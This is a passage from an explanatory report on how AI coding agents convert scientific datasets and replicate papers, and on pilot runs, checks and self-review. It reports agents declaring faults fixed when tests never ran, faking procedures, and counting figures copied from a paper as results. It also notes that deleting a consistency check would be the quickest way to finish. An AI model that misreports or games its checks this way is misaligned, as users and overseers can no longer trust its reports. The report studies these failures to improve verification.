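| Several agents, dividing up the two directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| The full Dude system | 80.4% | 93.7% |

The instruction alone helped find about five more of the 92 discrepancies but also produced more false alarms. In the full system, one agent first lists the paper's claims, splitting any sentence that contains several, and another looks for the code behind each claim and records whether it matches. Two more agents then do the same from the code to the paper. The system filters out trivial details, and further agents re-examine verdicts based on reading too much into the paper.

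The list forces a comparison for every claim, even those nobody suspects. But each agent in this system also has less to read and a narrower job, which may explain part of the gain. The discrepancies also concern methods in AI code rather than the meaning of fields in recorded data.

A prompt for data conversion could apply the same idea by asking the agent to write down what every value of each variable means, name a second source that would look different if those meanings were wrong, and compare the two. The agent would check `bp.R` against the lick events, and `choice` against the side of the stimulus on correct trials. Each of the eight datasets has at most six variables to predict, so this would add little work. Zhang and Branson did not test such a rule.

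Their most important recommendation for scientists who release data is to include working code that loads and analyses the files, because it shows how the original scientists interpreted each field. They also ask for unambiguous variable names and suggest publishing expected statistics that an agent can check its results against.

### Letting a person settle the conflicts

The neuroscience agents had to resolve every discrepancy themselves. In *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline* (April 2026), Birk, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give part of that job to a researcher. Their system, SHARP, runs on Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and is designed to rebuild a published analysis from its paper.

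The agent studies the paper, asks the researcher about anything unclear, and proposes a plan of about ten tasks. The researcher can change the plan, including which tasks end in a checkpoint. The agent then completes one task at a time, using specialised agents to extract details from the paper, write code and tests, handle statistics and criticise the result. At a checkpoint it stops, summarises its work, explains how to run it and points out likely problems. The researcher then approves the work or asks for revisions.

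SHARP compares the agent's program with the paper's description, and the program's results with the published ones. The second comparison is a stronger check than any available to the neuroscience agents, because the paper reports a value for the exact quantity the program computes. The agent could also look at public code for the paper, and occasionally did.

Birk and colleagues tested the system on one paper from particle physics. The task is to recognise jets (narrow sprays of particles) that come from a top quark. Besides accuracy, the paper reports background rejection at settings that keep 50% or 30% of the top-quark jets. A rejection of 325 means that one unwanted jet in 325 gets through.

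| | Accuracy | Rejection, keeping 50% | Rejection, keeping 30% | Messages from the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.937 | 325 ± 5 | 1,262 ± 49 | |
| Run 1 | 0.938 | 318 ± 7 | 1,278 ± 41 | 9 |
| Run 2 | 0.938 | 317 ± 7 | 1,188 ± 41 | 24 |
| Run 3 | 0.938 | 323 ± 6 | 1,147 ± 50 | 31 |

The results are close, with hints of small differences in the last measure of rejection. Each run took about one working day. The researcher's contribution varied a good deal. A language model classified 3 of the researcher's messages in the first run, 10 in the second and 15 in the third as necessary for staying faithful to the paper. Most of the others were about workflow.

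So SHARP can reproduce this analysis with a person's help, but the test doesn't show how much the checkpoints contributed, because Birk and colleagues reproduced only one paper and did not run the agent without a researcher for comparison. They report that the agent sometimes departed from the paper in details such as the learning rate schedule, which controls how quickly the model adjusts during training. Repeated requests to cross-check usually caught these departures.

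A more serious error during development gave the classifier the answers. The public dataset stores the true answer for each jet as an additional particle, which the program loaded by mistake. The automated tests did not detect the error. It did not occur in the three reported runs, where the agent wrote around 100 tests that exercised 99% of the main code. But an agent that mistakes the extra particle for ordinary data will probably write tests with the same mistake. The published accuracy is a more independent check, because a classifier that could see the answers should score well above 0.937.

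## Testing on a small sample before the full run

A conversion script based on a correct understanding of the data can still crash on the fortieth recording, take all night, or write a file that the decoder cannot load. The pilot run in Zhang and Branson's prompt should reveal such problems early.

### From two sessions to the full dataset

The agent builds the pilot into its script. `convert_data.py` has to accept a `--sample` option, which limits it to two sessions, and a `--show-processing` option, which plots every processing step so that a person can see whether the signals line up in time. The work then goes in this order:

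1. Convert the two sessions and inspect the output and the plots. Time each step and estimate how long the full conversion will take, allowing for longer sessions. If the estimate is over 15 minutes, speed up the code.
2. Validate the format with a program that the agent receives, and compare the range of each variable with what the paper leads one to expect.
3. Train the decoder on the sample. Its error should fall during training, and its accuracy should be above chance for every variable.
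4. Convert everything. If the script looks like taking more than 1.5 times as long as estimated, stop it and fix the slow part. Then validate the format again.
5. Review the conversion against the original files, the released code and the paper, and look for edge cases such as a trial that starts one time step late.
6. Train the decoder on the full dataset.
7. Review again, this time looking into any variable with accuracy below 1.5 times chance or below the figure in the paper.

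If a review reveals a fault, the agent fixes it, repeats the affected steps and then repeats every check in that review. A fault therefore takes more work to correct the later the agent finds it.

A pilot run needs at least two sessions to show whether sessions are consistent with each other. If a script numbers a variable's classes differently in each session, a test on one session won't reveal the problem.

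The time limits don't always work. Zhang and Branson also tried Terminus, an agent that comes with the Harbor framework, and had to stop two of its runs under the revised prompt. These had either spent hours on a single slow command or sat idle after finishing.

### When a pilot pays for itself

Let *C* be the cost of the full run and *p* the chance that it would fail because of some fault in the program. Without a pilot, the agent finds the fault at the end and has to repeat the run, so the expected waste is *p* × *C*. If a pilot reveals a share *d* of such faults, it saves *p* × *d* × *C* on average. A pilot that costs *c* is worth running when

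*c* < *p* × *d* × *C*.

In an invented example, a pilot takes 20 minutes, the full run takes 10 hours and has a 40% chance of failure, and the pilot reveals half of the faults. The pilot saves an expected 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 hours, or 1 hour 40 minutes after subtracting its own running time. With the other figures unchanged, it would break even if it revealed only one fault in twelve.

The formula holds only if a faulty run always finishes and somebody then notices the fault. A script that crashes halfway wastes only half of *C*, while an unnoticed fault can waste far more than *C* because people go on to analyse the bad data.

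Full conversions in the neuroscience study were much shorter than 10 hours, since the prompt aims for 15 minutes or less. With the same *p* and *d*, a 15-minute conversion leaves an expected saving of only 3 minutes. But a pilot on two sessions is also very short. If the time needed is proportional to the number of sessions, a pilot on *n* of *N* sessions costs *nC*/*N*, and the condition becomes

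*n*/*N* < *p* × *d*.

Majnik2025 has the fewest sessions of the eight datasets, 41, and two sessions are about 5% of that total. This is well below the 20% that the invented figures give for *p* × *d*. The calculation leaves out the time and tokens the agent spends inspecting the sample, which hardly depend on the sample's size.

No experiment in the study measures *d*, the effect of the pilot alone, because even the original short prompt asks the agent for a converted sample and a log of the sample decoder.

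### How often a small sample misses a fault

Some faults affect every session, such as a misspelt field name, and any sample will contain them. Others affect only a fraction *f* of the sessions. A single session picked at random is free of such a fault with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* random sessions all miss it with probability

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of sessions with the fault | Missed by 2 sessions | Missed by 3 | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 |
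|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 25% | 56% | 42% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If a fault affects 5% of the sessions in a large dataset, a pilot run needs 59 randomly chosen sessions to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The Majnik2025 and Hasnain2024 datasets each contain fewer than 59 sessions.

A pilot can save more time than it takes and still miss most of these faults. Three sessions catch a 5% fault about 14% of the time. If every fault in the 10-hour example were of this kind, the expected saving would be 0.4 × 0.14 × 10 hours, or about 34 minutes, which is more than the 20 minutes the pilot takes. But six out of seven such faults would get through to the full run, so a clean pilot is weak evidence that the rest of the data will convert properly.

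The formula also assumes that the sessions are chosen at random. The prompt doesn't specify which two sessions to use, and the simplest program takes the first two on the list. Lists of recordings are usually sorted by animal or date, so the first two probably come from the same mouse, equipment and week. If the laboratory changed its camera halfway through the experiment, the agent cannot find a problem with the new camera by testing these two sessions, however often it repeats the pilot.

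Testing only the smallest files is fast but can miss faults, because a short recording has had less time for anything to go wrong. If a camera loses a frame at random about once an hour, an hour-long recording has a 63% chance of containing at least one gap, compared with 15% for a ten-minute recording. Testing small files also won't show whether a large one will exceed the computer's memory.

It helps if the pilot includes at least one session from each recording device. The two types of microscope in Allen2P record at different speeds, about 31 frames per second for a single plane and about 11 for several planes. One Codex run divided the activity into 100-millisecond steps and summed the values within each step. On the slower microscope, a step holds roughly one frame, so the total depends heavily on whether a frame happens to fall inside it. At 31 frames per second, a step holds about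 three frames, so a pilot on two single-plane sessions would show little sign of this problem.

The Allen2P session error is also invisible in single-plane sessions, where there is nothing to split.

If the slower microscope had made a fifth of the recordings, three sessions chosen at random would miss it 51% of the time, but taking one session from each microscope would always include it. The agent would still have to look for the difference, for example by counting the frames in each time step. Sampling by device also doesn't help catch faults that occur at random on every device.

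### Dropped camera frames

Majnik2025 has this kind of partial fault. A camera filmed the mice at 30 frames per second, and each brain image triggered one video frame. The agents had to align motion energy, which has one value per video frame, with the neural activity. In some sessions the camera dropped a few frames, so those sessions have fewer motion values than brain images.

The dataset's readme explains how to find the gaps. One file holds the time of each frame, and another holds the interval between successive frames. An interval twice the normal length means one frame is missing. A correct program matches each motion value to its correct frame and interpolates the missing values.

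All three Codex runs and one Claude Code run did this. The other two Claude Code runs stretched the shorter signal evenly until it had the right length. If the camera took ten frames and lost the fourth, the nine remaining values would end up here:

| Frame the value belongs to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where stretching puts it | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10 |

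Only the first and last values are in the right place. One lost frame shifts the others by less than a thirtieth of a second, and the shift grows with the number of frames lost together. If the camera lost 30 frames in a row halfway through a session, the values on either side of the gap would be off by half a second.

The code that Zhang and Branson reproduce from one of the faulty runs first compares the two lengths and returns the signal unchanged if they match. The code from the correct Claude Code run does the same. Both programs therefore give identical results on a session without dropped frames, so checking those results can't show which one is correct.

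A pilot that included an affected session might not have helped either. Stretching produces a signal of the correct length, so the format check passes and nothing crashes. One of the two faulty runs passed every outcome check, including decoder accuracy. The agents had also noticed, or at least expected, that the lengths could differ, since they wrote code for that case, but they chose a bad repair.

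Two easy additions to the pilot would work better than a larger random sample. The agent could compare the number of motion values with the number of brain images in all 41 sessions, which requires no conversion, and then add a session where the two differ to the sample. It could also create the fault itself by deleting a few frames and their timestamps from a complete session, then check whether the program puts the remaining values back in their original positions. A program that stretched the signal evenly would fail that test. Zhang and Branson tried neither addition.

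### A full run that ended with no output

One of the later runs, by Claude Code with Opus 5 on Sosa2024, failed in the opposite way. The agent's script worked on the sample, but during the full conversion, a consistency check the agent had written into the script found a mismatch and stopped the program. The agent worked out the cause but ended the session without fixing the code, so the run produced no converted dataset.

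Zhang and Branson count this run as failing every check. Of the 24 Opus 5 runs with the revised prompt, only this one produced nothing, and the other two runs on the same dataset passed all the outcome checks. So the model could do the task, and the agent had already done the harder part by finding the cause.

The pilot missed the problem, as small samples often do, but the consistency check caught it. For a scientist, a program that stops with a clear error is better than one that writes bad data without warning. The loss occurred because the agent decided to stop there and nobody was available to tell it to continue.

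The prompt's completion criteria do little to prevent this, because they apply only to moving on to the next step, and the agent can end the run at any point. In a comparison where agents had to load the data through official software libraries, a Codex run on Zhang2025 also stopped early. It had opened the library in a mode that used only local files and could not find the full table of trials.

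The harness could check for the converted file before it lets a run end, and send the agent back to work if the file is missing. Gao and colleagues' ledger system similarly prevents the manager from finishing while a sample test is failing. The rule would need some care in data conversion, because the quickest way for the agent to get the file written is to delete the consistency check.

### Staged experiments in CodeScientist

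A scientific experiment can start with a pilot, just as a data conversion can, but the sample may also have to show whether an effect is real. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes research ideas from published papers, then writes the code for an experiment, runs it and reports the result. Its experiments are about language-model agents, mostly in text-based games.

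Every experiment comes in three sizes, and the program selects one with a single setting. One experiment tested whether a model's confidence in its predictions about a cooking game matched their accuracy.

| Setting | Purpose | Usual size for tests of an agent | Size in the confidence experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MINI_PILOT` | find bugs within a few minutes | 2–3 games of 10–20 steps | 3 games of 10 steps |
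| `PILOT` | see within an hour or two whether the results look promising | 25–50 games of up to 50 steps | 20 games of 25 steps |
| `FULL_EXPERIMENT` | obtain the final result | all the data | 200 games of 50 steps |

The confidence experiment makes one prediction per step and grows from 30 predictions to 500 and then to 10,000. The two smaller runs don't use the test data, so that nobody adjusts the program to fit it. If a serious bug appears later, the system can go back to the smallest size and test a fix on only 30 predictions. When an experiment runs too slowly, the system's instructions are to use less data and keep the method the same, since a pilot of a different method would reveal little about the real one.

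Jansen and colleagues write that the system moves on to the full experiment automatically once the pilot succeeds. In the planning prompt in their appendix, however, they tell the system to stop after `PILOT` so that a person can check the results and change the setting.

The system made five attempts at each of 50 ideas. Only 41% of the 250 attempts produced a completed experiment. Another 32% used up their 25 rounds of debugging, 18% ran out of time, and in 9% the code was too long for the model to write out. The average attempt cost $4.23 and took a little over two hours. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the completion rate is weak evidence about current agents. The study had no comparison without pilots, so it doesn't show how much money the staging saved.

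From the completed experiments, the system put forward 19 discoveries, of which 6 survived review by outside researchers and a closer examination by one of the paper's authors. Three of the 13 rejected discoveries disappeared when that author repeated the experiments with more samples. In each of these three, a modified agent had seemed to beat a standard one. All three outside reviewers, who saw only the system's written reports, had accepted these results as reasonably sound and at least slightly new.

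Chance can produce large differences in a small sample. If two equally good agents each have a 50% chance of winning any game and each plays 20, one will finish at least three wins ahead about 43% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points or more. If each plays 200, a gap that large appears about 0.3% of the time. Three games are enough to reveal a bug that affects every game, but detecting a modest difference between two agents may take hundreds.

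The system also selected results that looked interesting, which makes chance findings more likely to be included. Jansen and colleagues add that they probably missed real effects too, because only very large effects would stand out in such small samples. A pilot this small is therefore a poor reason to abandon an idea, unless it shows that the experiment cannot work at all.

More data would not have changed the verdict on most of the other rejected discoveries. In six cases, the comparison was too easy, often because the new agent only had to beat one that acted at random. Two more had serious errors in the code. In one, the report attributed an agent's success to a map of facts that the agent built and verified, but the agent never used the map and chose its actions at random. The program raises no errors at any run size, and Jansen and colleagues found the unused map only by reading the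 code. They had seen the system fake procedures that it was unsure how to write, and their debugging prompt explicitly warns against this.

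## Why passing a check does not show that the work is right

One Claude Code run on Allen2P averaged the neural activity in 750-millisecond bins, each covering one image and the grey screen after it. This cut a typical trial from 265 time steps to about 12, so the data could not be used to study how the response to an image rises and fades. Zhang and Branson rated the choice *incorrect*. Yet a decoder trained on this version predicted four of the five variables better than one trained on the reference version.

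| Variable | Guessing | Reference | 750-millisecond version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed | 20.0% | 35.0% | 43.0% |
| Pupil diameter | 20.0% | 43.3% | 47.6% |
| Image shown | 6.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| Image change | 50.0% | 58.7% | 67.9% |
| Trial outcome | 25.0% | 32.3% | 31.6% |

Averaging probably helped because it removes noise. The slower microscope takes about 8 frames in 750 milliseconds and the faster one about 23. If the noise in successive frames were independent, averaging would cut it to about a third on the slower microscope and a fifth on the faster one. Decoder accuracy measures how well the data predict behaviour, and a less detailed version of the data can predict it better.

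A worse conversion also scored well on Zhong2025. The Codex run that kept 2.5% of the neurons and dropped the primary visual cortex reached 64% accuracy on position, against 31% for the reference and 25% for guessing. It also beat the reference on the mouse's running speed and on which stimulus the mouse saw.

The structured prompt encourages agents to trust such results. It describes high accuracy as "an indicator that data conversion has been done correctly". It tells the agent to investigate low accuracy, but to investigate high accuracy only when the decoder does much better on its training data than on new data. An agent that saw the 750-millisecond results would have had little reason to check the conversion again.

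The Allen2P run did fail Zhang and Branson's outcome checks, because its trials had far fewer time steps than the reference's. But good work can also fail that comparison. On Majnik2025, all six runs used trials with twice as many time steps as the reference's. This choice fitted the analysis in the paper, so Zhang and Branson left trial length out of the score for that dataset.

### Whether a check ran, passed and supports the claim

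When an agent reports that its work is finished because the tests pass, the report is right only if the tests ran, they passed, and the work does what the user wanted. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines how some of these conditions can hold when others don't. It covers 118 attempts by two fairly small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, to repair faults in 31 programming tasks.

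In one attempt to repair a fault in Django, a Python framework for building websites, Devstral used a name without importing it. The test program calls the edited function while starting up, so it crashed before running either of the requested tests, but Devstral still declared the fault fixed.

In another Django task, the tests ran and passed, but the repair was wrong. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it on, and calling `flush()` sends it immediately. Django wraps the output in its own object, and calling `flush()` on that object did nothing. The project's test writes a message, calls `flush()`, writes a second message, and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point.

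Qwen changed the code so that every write triggers a flush, but did not fix `flush()` itself. The test passes because the two writes trigger flushes. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call to `flush()`, the repair failed. It also crashed on output objects that can write but have no flush function, although those objects had worked before the repair.

| Version | Project's test | Calling `flush()` works | Output without a flush function works |
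|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | no | yes |
| Qwen's repair | passes | no | no |
| Devstral's repair | passes | yes | yes |

The project's wider test suite already detected the fault in several other bad repairs in the study, so running all the tests is an easy first precaution. Gao chose tasks where such problems seemed likely, so the study can't show how common they are.

### Reading correct evidence wrongly

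An agent can also misreport good evidence. In a separate experiment, Gao gave two models the results of 16 checks. The record of a check was sometimes complete and sometimes missing, and the models saw the original problem description in only half the cases. The models had to report the facts, give a verdict, and claim no more than the evidence allowed.

Of 128 expected answers, 122 contained a verdict, and all 122 verdicts were correct. But 16 of those answers misstated a fact, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed too much. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed all 27 faulty answers. The other 95, or 74% of the 128 expected, had neither fault.

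Models also sometimes had the right facts but gave the wrong answer. In an earlier experiment, one model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it declined to decide even though it had the facts it needed. In a later test on four software libraries, four of 16 final answers, all on the same library, contradicted a test result that the model had just obtained.

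Gao also tested whether notes written by a model help with repairs. In one task, the model had to repair a fault in a C++ library for handling JSON, a common text format for data. It succeeded in all four attempts with notes and in one of two without them. But the notes were wrong about which part of the program was at fault. According to the notes, the function returned the wrong position in the list, whereas the original code returned the right position in all 32 test cases and got the contents of the list wrong in 12.

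A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the explanation next to it is true, and the same goes for the explanations in a worksheet.

In a small follow-up on two tasks, Gao tested which part of the notes helped. The model succeeded in all four attempts when given only the section that suggested a repair, once with the full note, and never without a note. The explanation in the full note may have distracted the model, or the shorter text may have been easier to use. Gao had picked both tasks because notes had helped on them before, and notes brought no consistent benefit on other tasks.

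### Who writes the check, when, and against what

Some checks are more likely than others to repeat the mistake they are supposed to find. An agent that has misunderstood a request will write the same misunderstanding into its tests. If it writes the tests after the program, it may also test what the program does instead of what the user asked for. What a check compares the work against matters most, because a program and its test can agree and both be wrong.

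| Check | Who writes it | When | What it compares the work with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validator | task author | before the code | the required layout | wrong values in the right layout |
| Decoder accuracy | task author | before the code | chance and the paper's results | swapped choice labels, lost detail |
| Planned consistency checks | agent | before the code | counts in the paper, code and data | errors that leave the counts unchanged |
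| Spot checks on original files | agent | after the code | the recorded values | a field whose meaning the agent misread |
| Agent's own software tests | agent | usually during coding | the agent's reading of the request | a misreading of the request |
| Hidden tests | task author | before the code | the intended behaviour | cases that the author did not consider |

An agent can write a useful check. For example, the check that stopped the Sosa2024 conversion caught a real mismatch because it compared quantities that had to agree, regardless of what the agent believed about them.

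A check can be flawed even if it comes from the task author. The flush test came from the Django project, and the decoder came from Zhang and Branson.

### What agents' own tests reveal

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how well coding agents can tell whether their own work is correct. It uses 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation, edits the code as it stood after the previous request, and submits its work when it thinks it is finished. Hidden tests then grade the submission. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the submission passed.

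On average, the ten models completed 51% of the chains, where completing a chain means that the final program passed every hidden test. Across 55,487 submissions, the models ran tests before 97% of them, but 59% of the failed submissions came after the agent's own tests had all passed.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often successful submissions followed a clean run. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a clean run. These numbers imply that about 61% of successful submissions also followed a clean run, almost the same share as among the failures. A user who knows that an agent's tests passed therefore learns almost nothing about whether a particular submission is correct.

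Testing may still have been useful. An agent that runs tests can find and repair faults before it submits, but this comparison covers only the faults left at the end, which the agent's tests had mostly not been written to find.

Some failures were also not the agents' fault. One model sorted all 4,787 failures by cause, and a second re-examined 1,733 doubtful ones by running the code. It labeled 795 of them, about a sixth of all the failures, as cases where the hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person checked these labels.

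Chains most often first went wrong when an agent broke something that already worked. In one example, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which wrap a function and alter what it does. It searched the project's history for older code that might depend on them, found that they were very recent, and concluded that it could redesign them freely. It had written the decorators itself a few requests earlier, in a conversation it could no longer see. Two hidden tests from that earlier request then failed.

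An undetected fault also makes later work harder. Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests twice, once on code with an undetected fault and once on the developers' code. The models failed 22% to 29% of the time on the faulty code, compared with 6% to 14% on the developers' code, although for one model the difference could be due to chance. When an agent's earlier code had passed the hidden tests, it was almost as good a basis for the next request as code written by people.

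### Completion criteria and self-review

Several completion criteria in Zhang and Branson's structured prompt depend entirely on the agent's judgement. The sample data must pass "manual inspection", the plots must show "no anomalies", and each of the two reviews ends when no issues remain.

An agent can meet the criterion for a review either by finding and fixing every fault or by not finding any, so a careless review ends sooner than a careful one. The prompt also tells the agent to describe its checks "to help convince the user that the conversion code works", which encourages it to list successes. An auditor would probably learn more from a list of what the agent is still unsure about.

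Self-review depends on how well a model can recognise mistakes. Zhang and Branson tested this by having Claude and Codex judge the 1,236 decisions that the human raters had scored. In one condition, the judges had only the paper, the released code and the task description. In the other, they also had the human reference solution and notes on the decisions behind it.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a judge that approved every decision would score 87%, the share that the first human rater found acceptable. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of faulty decisions flagged and the share of acceptable ones approved, so the same judge would score only 50%.

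| Judge | Faulty decisions flagged | Acceptable decisions approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no reference | 28% | 92% | 60% |
| Codex, no reference | 56% | 78% | 67% |
| Claude, with reference | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Codex, with reference | 86% | 69% | 78% |
| Second human rater | 60% | 95% | 77% |

The judges' ratings on the five-level scale correlated with the human ratings at about 0.25 without the reference and about 0.50 with it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two humans' ratings correlated with each other at 0.607.

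With the reference, the judges matched the second human on balanced accuracy but made different mistakes. They caught more of the faults but also wrongly objected to many more acceptable decisions, often because a solution differed superficially from the reference. The two judges also agreed with each other more than either agreed with a human.

An agent that reviews its own conversion has no reference solution, so it is more like the weaker judges. Without the reference, Claude flagged only 27 of the 94 faulty decisions in Claude Code's runs, and Codex flagged 39 of the 65 in its own. Zhang and Branson found no sign that having one company's model judge the other's work solved the problem.

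Every run had already been through the prompt's two self-reviews when the judges saw it, so these numbers cover only the faults that remained, which were presumably harder to find. Nobody counted the faults that the agents corrected along the way, so the benefit of the reviews is unknown. An agent reviewing its own work can run new tests and fix what it finds, but it has the same false beliefs as when it wrote the script.

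Cuadron and Gupta found similar weaknesses in how models judge ordinary software. They showed ten models equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to the same requests, without saying who wrote them, and asked whether each was right. The models answered correctly 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect solutions. The other three were stricter, but rejected about half of the correct ones.

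### Tying completion to outside evidence

The best counterargument is that a workflow can require evidence beyond the agent's own assertions. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes one such workflow, Paper-replication, in which an agent reproduces a paper's computed results without access to the original code. Hans and Bilionis built it because agents given only a prompt often stopped partway or treated their own progress reports as evidence. Some counted a figure copied from the paper as a successful replication.

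The agent first lists every result it must reproduce, and each one becomes a target. Suppose a paper reports a prediction error below 5%. Before the agent can mark that target as matched, it has to record five things:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | its own program gives an error of 3.8% |
| Run record | the run that produced the number |
| Provenance | the code, settings and random seed, and the passages of the paper that justify them |
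| Comparison | 3.8% is below 5%, so the result meets the rule for this target |
| Place in the report | the section where a reader can find the result |

Programs outside the agent then check the records. They compare digital fingerprints of the files to detect figures copied from the paper, but they could miss an altered copy. The run is complete only when every target has accepted evidence and the final report exists. If the agent lacks the data or computing power for a target, the target must stay unmatched, with the reason recorded.

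Hans and Bilionis ran the workflow twelve times on four papers. All twelve runs completed, with all 158 targets matched. A run counts as complete only if every target is matched, so the completion of all twelve runs is more informative than the perfect score. Every run used the workflow, so the results don't show how much better it is than a plain prompt.

The runs also differed in how they divided the same paper into targets, how close they came to the published numbers, and which rules they used for accepting a match. The agent writes the rule for each target itself, and the workflow makes that choice visible but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. If a paper reports an error of 1%, one run might accept anything below 5% while another accepts only results between 0.8% and 1.2%. An error of 4% would then count as a match in the first run and a failure in the second.

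A similar record, which Zhang and Branson did not try, could have exposed the 750-millisecond average. The original files contain the time of every frame, at about 11 or 31 frames per second depending on the microscope, while the converted data had 1.3 time steps per second. If the agent had been required to record both rates and justify the difference, a reader could have questioned the choice at once.

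Writing the tests before the program exists also makes them more independent. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), Claude Code wrote new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. An agent first turned each manual into a list of required behaviours and a set of tests. Other agents then designed and wrote the program, which had to pass every test. Where the manual was unclear, a person decided what it meant. Tests written this way can't be based on faults in the program, but they can still reflect a misreading of the manual.

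The finished programs then received large amounts of random input, a method called fuzzing. They were typically as reliable as the versions written by people, and often more so. But even though they had passed their own tests, some still failed, and they were more likely than the human versions to get stuck in an endless loop. Because Shafique and colleagues compared them with human-written programs, the results don't show how much the early tests contributed.

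An outside check can help even if it gives the agent very little information. In another part of their study, Cuadron and Gupta responded to each failed request with a message saying only that verification had failed, and allowed the agent one attempt at a repair. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. In a related test with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help.

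The repairs also led agents to break working features in more of the chains. False alarms had a small effect. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of completed chains fell by at most two percentage points.

More specific feedback worked better than repeating the bare message. With the bare message, two of the models made a repair in about 30% of cases after one round and in 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. So if an agent converting data produces lick directions that disagree with the recorded licks on 40 trials, its supervisor should tell it that instead of asking it to check its work again.

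## Do structured prompts raise scores?

Zhang and Branson repeated their eight conversions with a shorter prompt, a revised prompt, newer models and a different harness. Changing the prompt and using newer models both raised the share of decisions that judges accepted. But with the newer models and the revised prompt, 11 of 48 runs passed every outcome check, the same number as before. Results from experiments with other kinds of guidance for coding agents vary even more, from a small loss to a large gain.

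### What the prompts contained

Zhang and Branson compare their 5,400-word structured prompt, which they call "maximal", with a "minimal" prompt of about 1,500 words. Both prompts describe the task, the reference materials, the output format and the decoder in the same way. The minimal prompt leaves out the list of critical constraints at the top, the section on the Python environment, the 14-step workflow and the worksheet template.

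It still contains traces of all three requirements. Only a later version, the revised minimal prompt, drops them.

| | Minimal | Maximal | Revised minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | must exist at the end | must come first, follow the template and stay up to date | not required |
| Comparing sources | compare statistics with the paper and invent sanity checks | the same, plus a table of discrepancies to resolve before planning | match the paper and code where applicable |
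| Pilot run | hand in a converted sample and the log of a decoder trained on it | convert and test two sessions before the full run | not required |

Comparing the minimal and maximal prompts therefore mostly measures the effect of telling the agent when and how to do these things. An agent given the minimal prompt could leave its notes and sample conversion until after the full conversion.

After studying the agents' errors, Zhang and Branson changed the maximal prompt in four ways (and tested the result on the same eight datasets):

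- Agents must match the paper's processing only where it suits the new task.
- Agents learn that an expert's decisions are the standard, and that a different decision is acceptable if it is equally well justified. The original prompt did mention a comparison with human-written code, but only for statistics and decoder accuracy. It asked for decisions that were reasonable and matched the paper and its code.
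- Some variables have more explicit definitions. The prompt now lists every category, including those for missing values such as "no lick", and gives the boundaries between classes or the rule for dividing a session into trials. These changes are substantial for five datasets and minor for the other three.
- File paths are complete, and a reminder not to look outside the working directory is gone.

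The new definitions give the agent facts about the task rather than a procedure to follow. They probably explain some of the clearest improvements. With the original prompt, all 12 runs on Chen2024 and Hasnain2024 produced the wrong number of classes because they left out the category for missing data. With the revised prompt and newer models, 10 of 12 produced the right number. On Majnik2025, all six original runs used trials twice as long as the reference's, and all six later runs matched the reference. A newer model might have done somewhat better anyway, but it couldn't have worked out through skill alone which trial length the human reference used.

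### What improved, and at what cost

For these comparisons, Zhang and Branson used the two agent judges that had access to the reference solution and computed the average share of acceptable decisions per run. Prompt engineering and newer models each raised this score significantly. The best combination, Opus 5 with the revised prompt, reached 91%.

That figure is not comparable with the 85% and 89% that the first human rater gave the original runs, because the judges are stricter. When a decision counted as faulty only if both judges flagged it, they accepted about 76% of the decisions in the original 48 runs, while the human rater accepted 87%. The judges also penalise superficial differences from the reference, so some of the gain may come from definitions that steered agents towards the reference's choices, even where an alternative would have been just as good.

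The outcome-based scores moved in similar directions, but they varied so much between datasets that only one comparison was statistically significant.

Changing the harness had mixed effects. The Opus model did about as well in Terminus as in Claude Code, but GPT-5.6 did worse in Terminus than in Codex, possibly because it ended its runs sooner. With the revised maximal prompt, the median GPT-5.6 run took 68 steps in Terminus and 160 in Codex.

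For the four datasets that have an official software library, Zhang and Branson also tested a rule that agents must load the data through it. The agents almost always complied, but neither score changed significantly. An agent can still misread the sign of the `choice` field even when the library returns the field correctly.

The longer prompts cost roughly two to three times as many tokens:

| Models | Prompt | Claude Code, median tokens per run | Codex, median tokens per run |
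|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | minimal | 5.5 million | 13 million |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | maximal | 12 million | 25 million |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 | revised minimal | 6.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 | revised maximal | 19 million | 15 million |

With the original models, the maximal prompt also lengthened the median run from 41 to 56 minutes for Claude Code and from 25 to 62 minutes for Codex. Even a modest reduction in errors would justify the extra time for a laboratory that converts a dataset once and uses it for years.

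### Why full success stayed at 11 of 48

The unchanged total hides several changes in individual datasets.

| Dataset | Original prompt, older models | Revised prompt, newer models |
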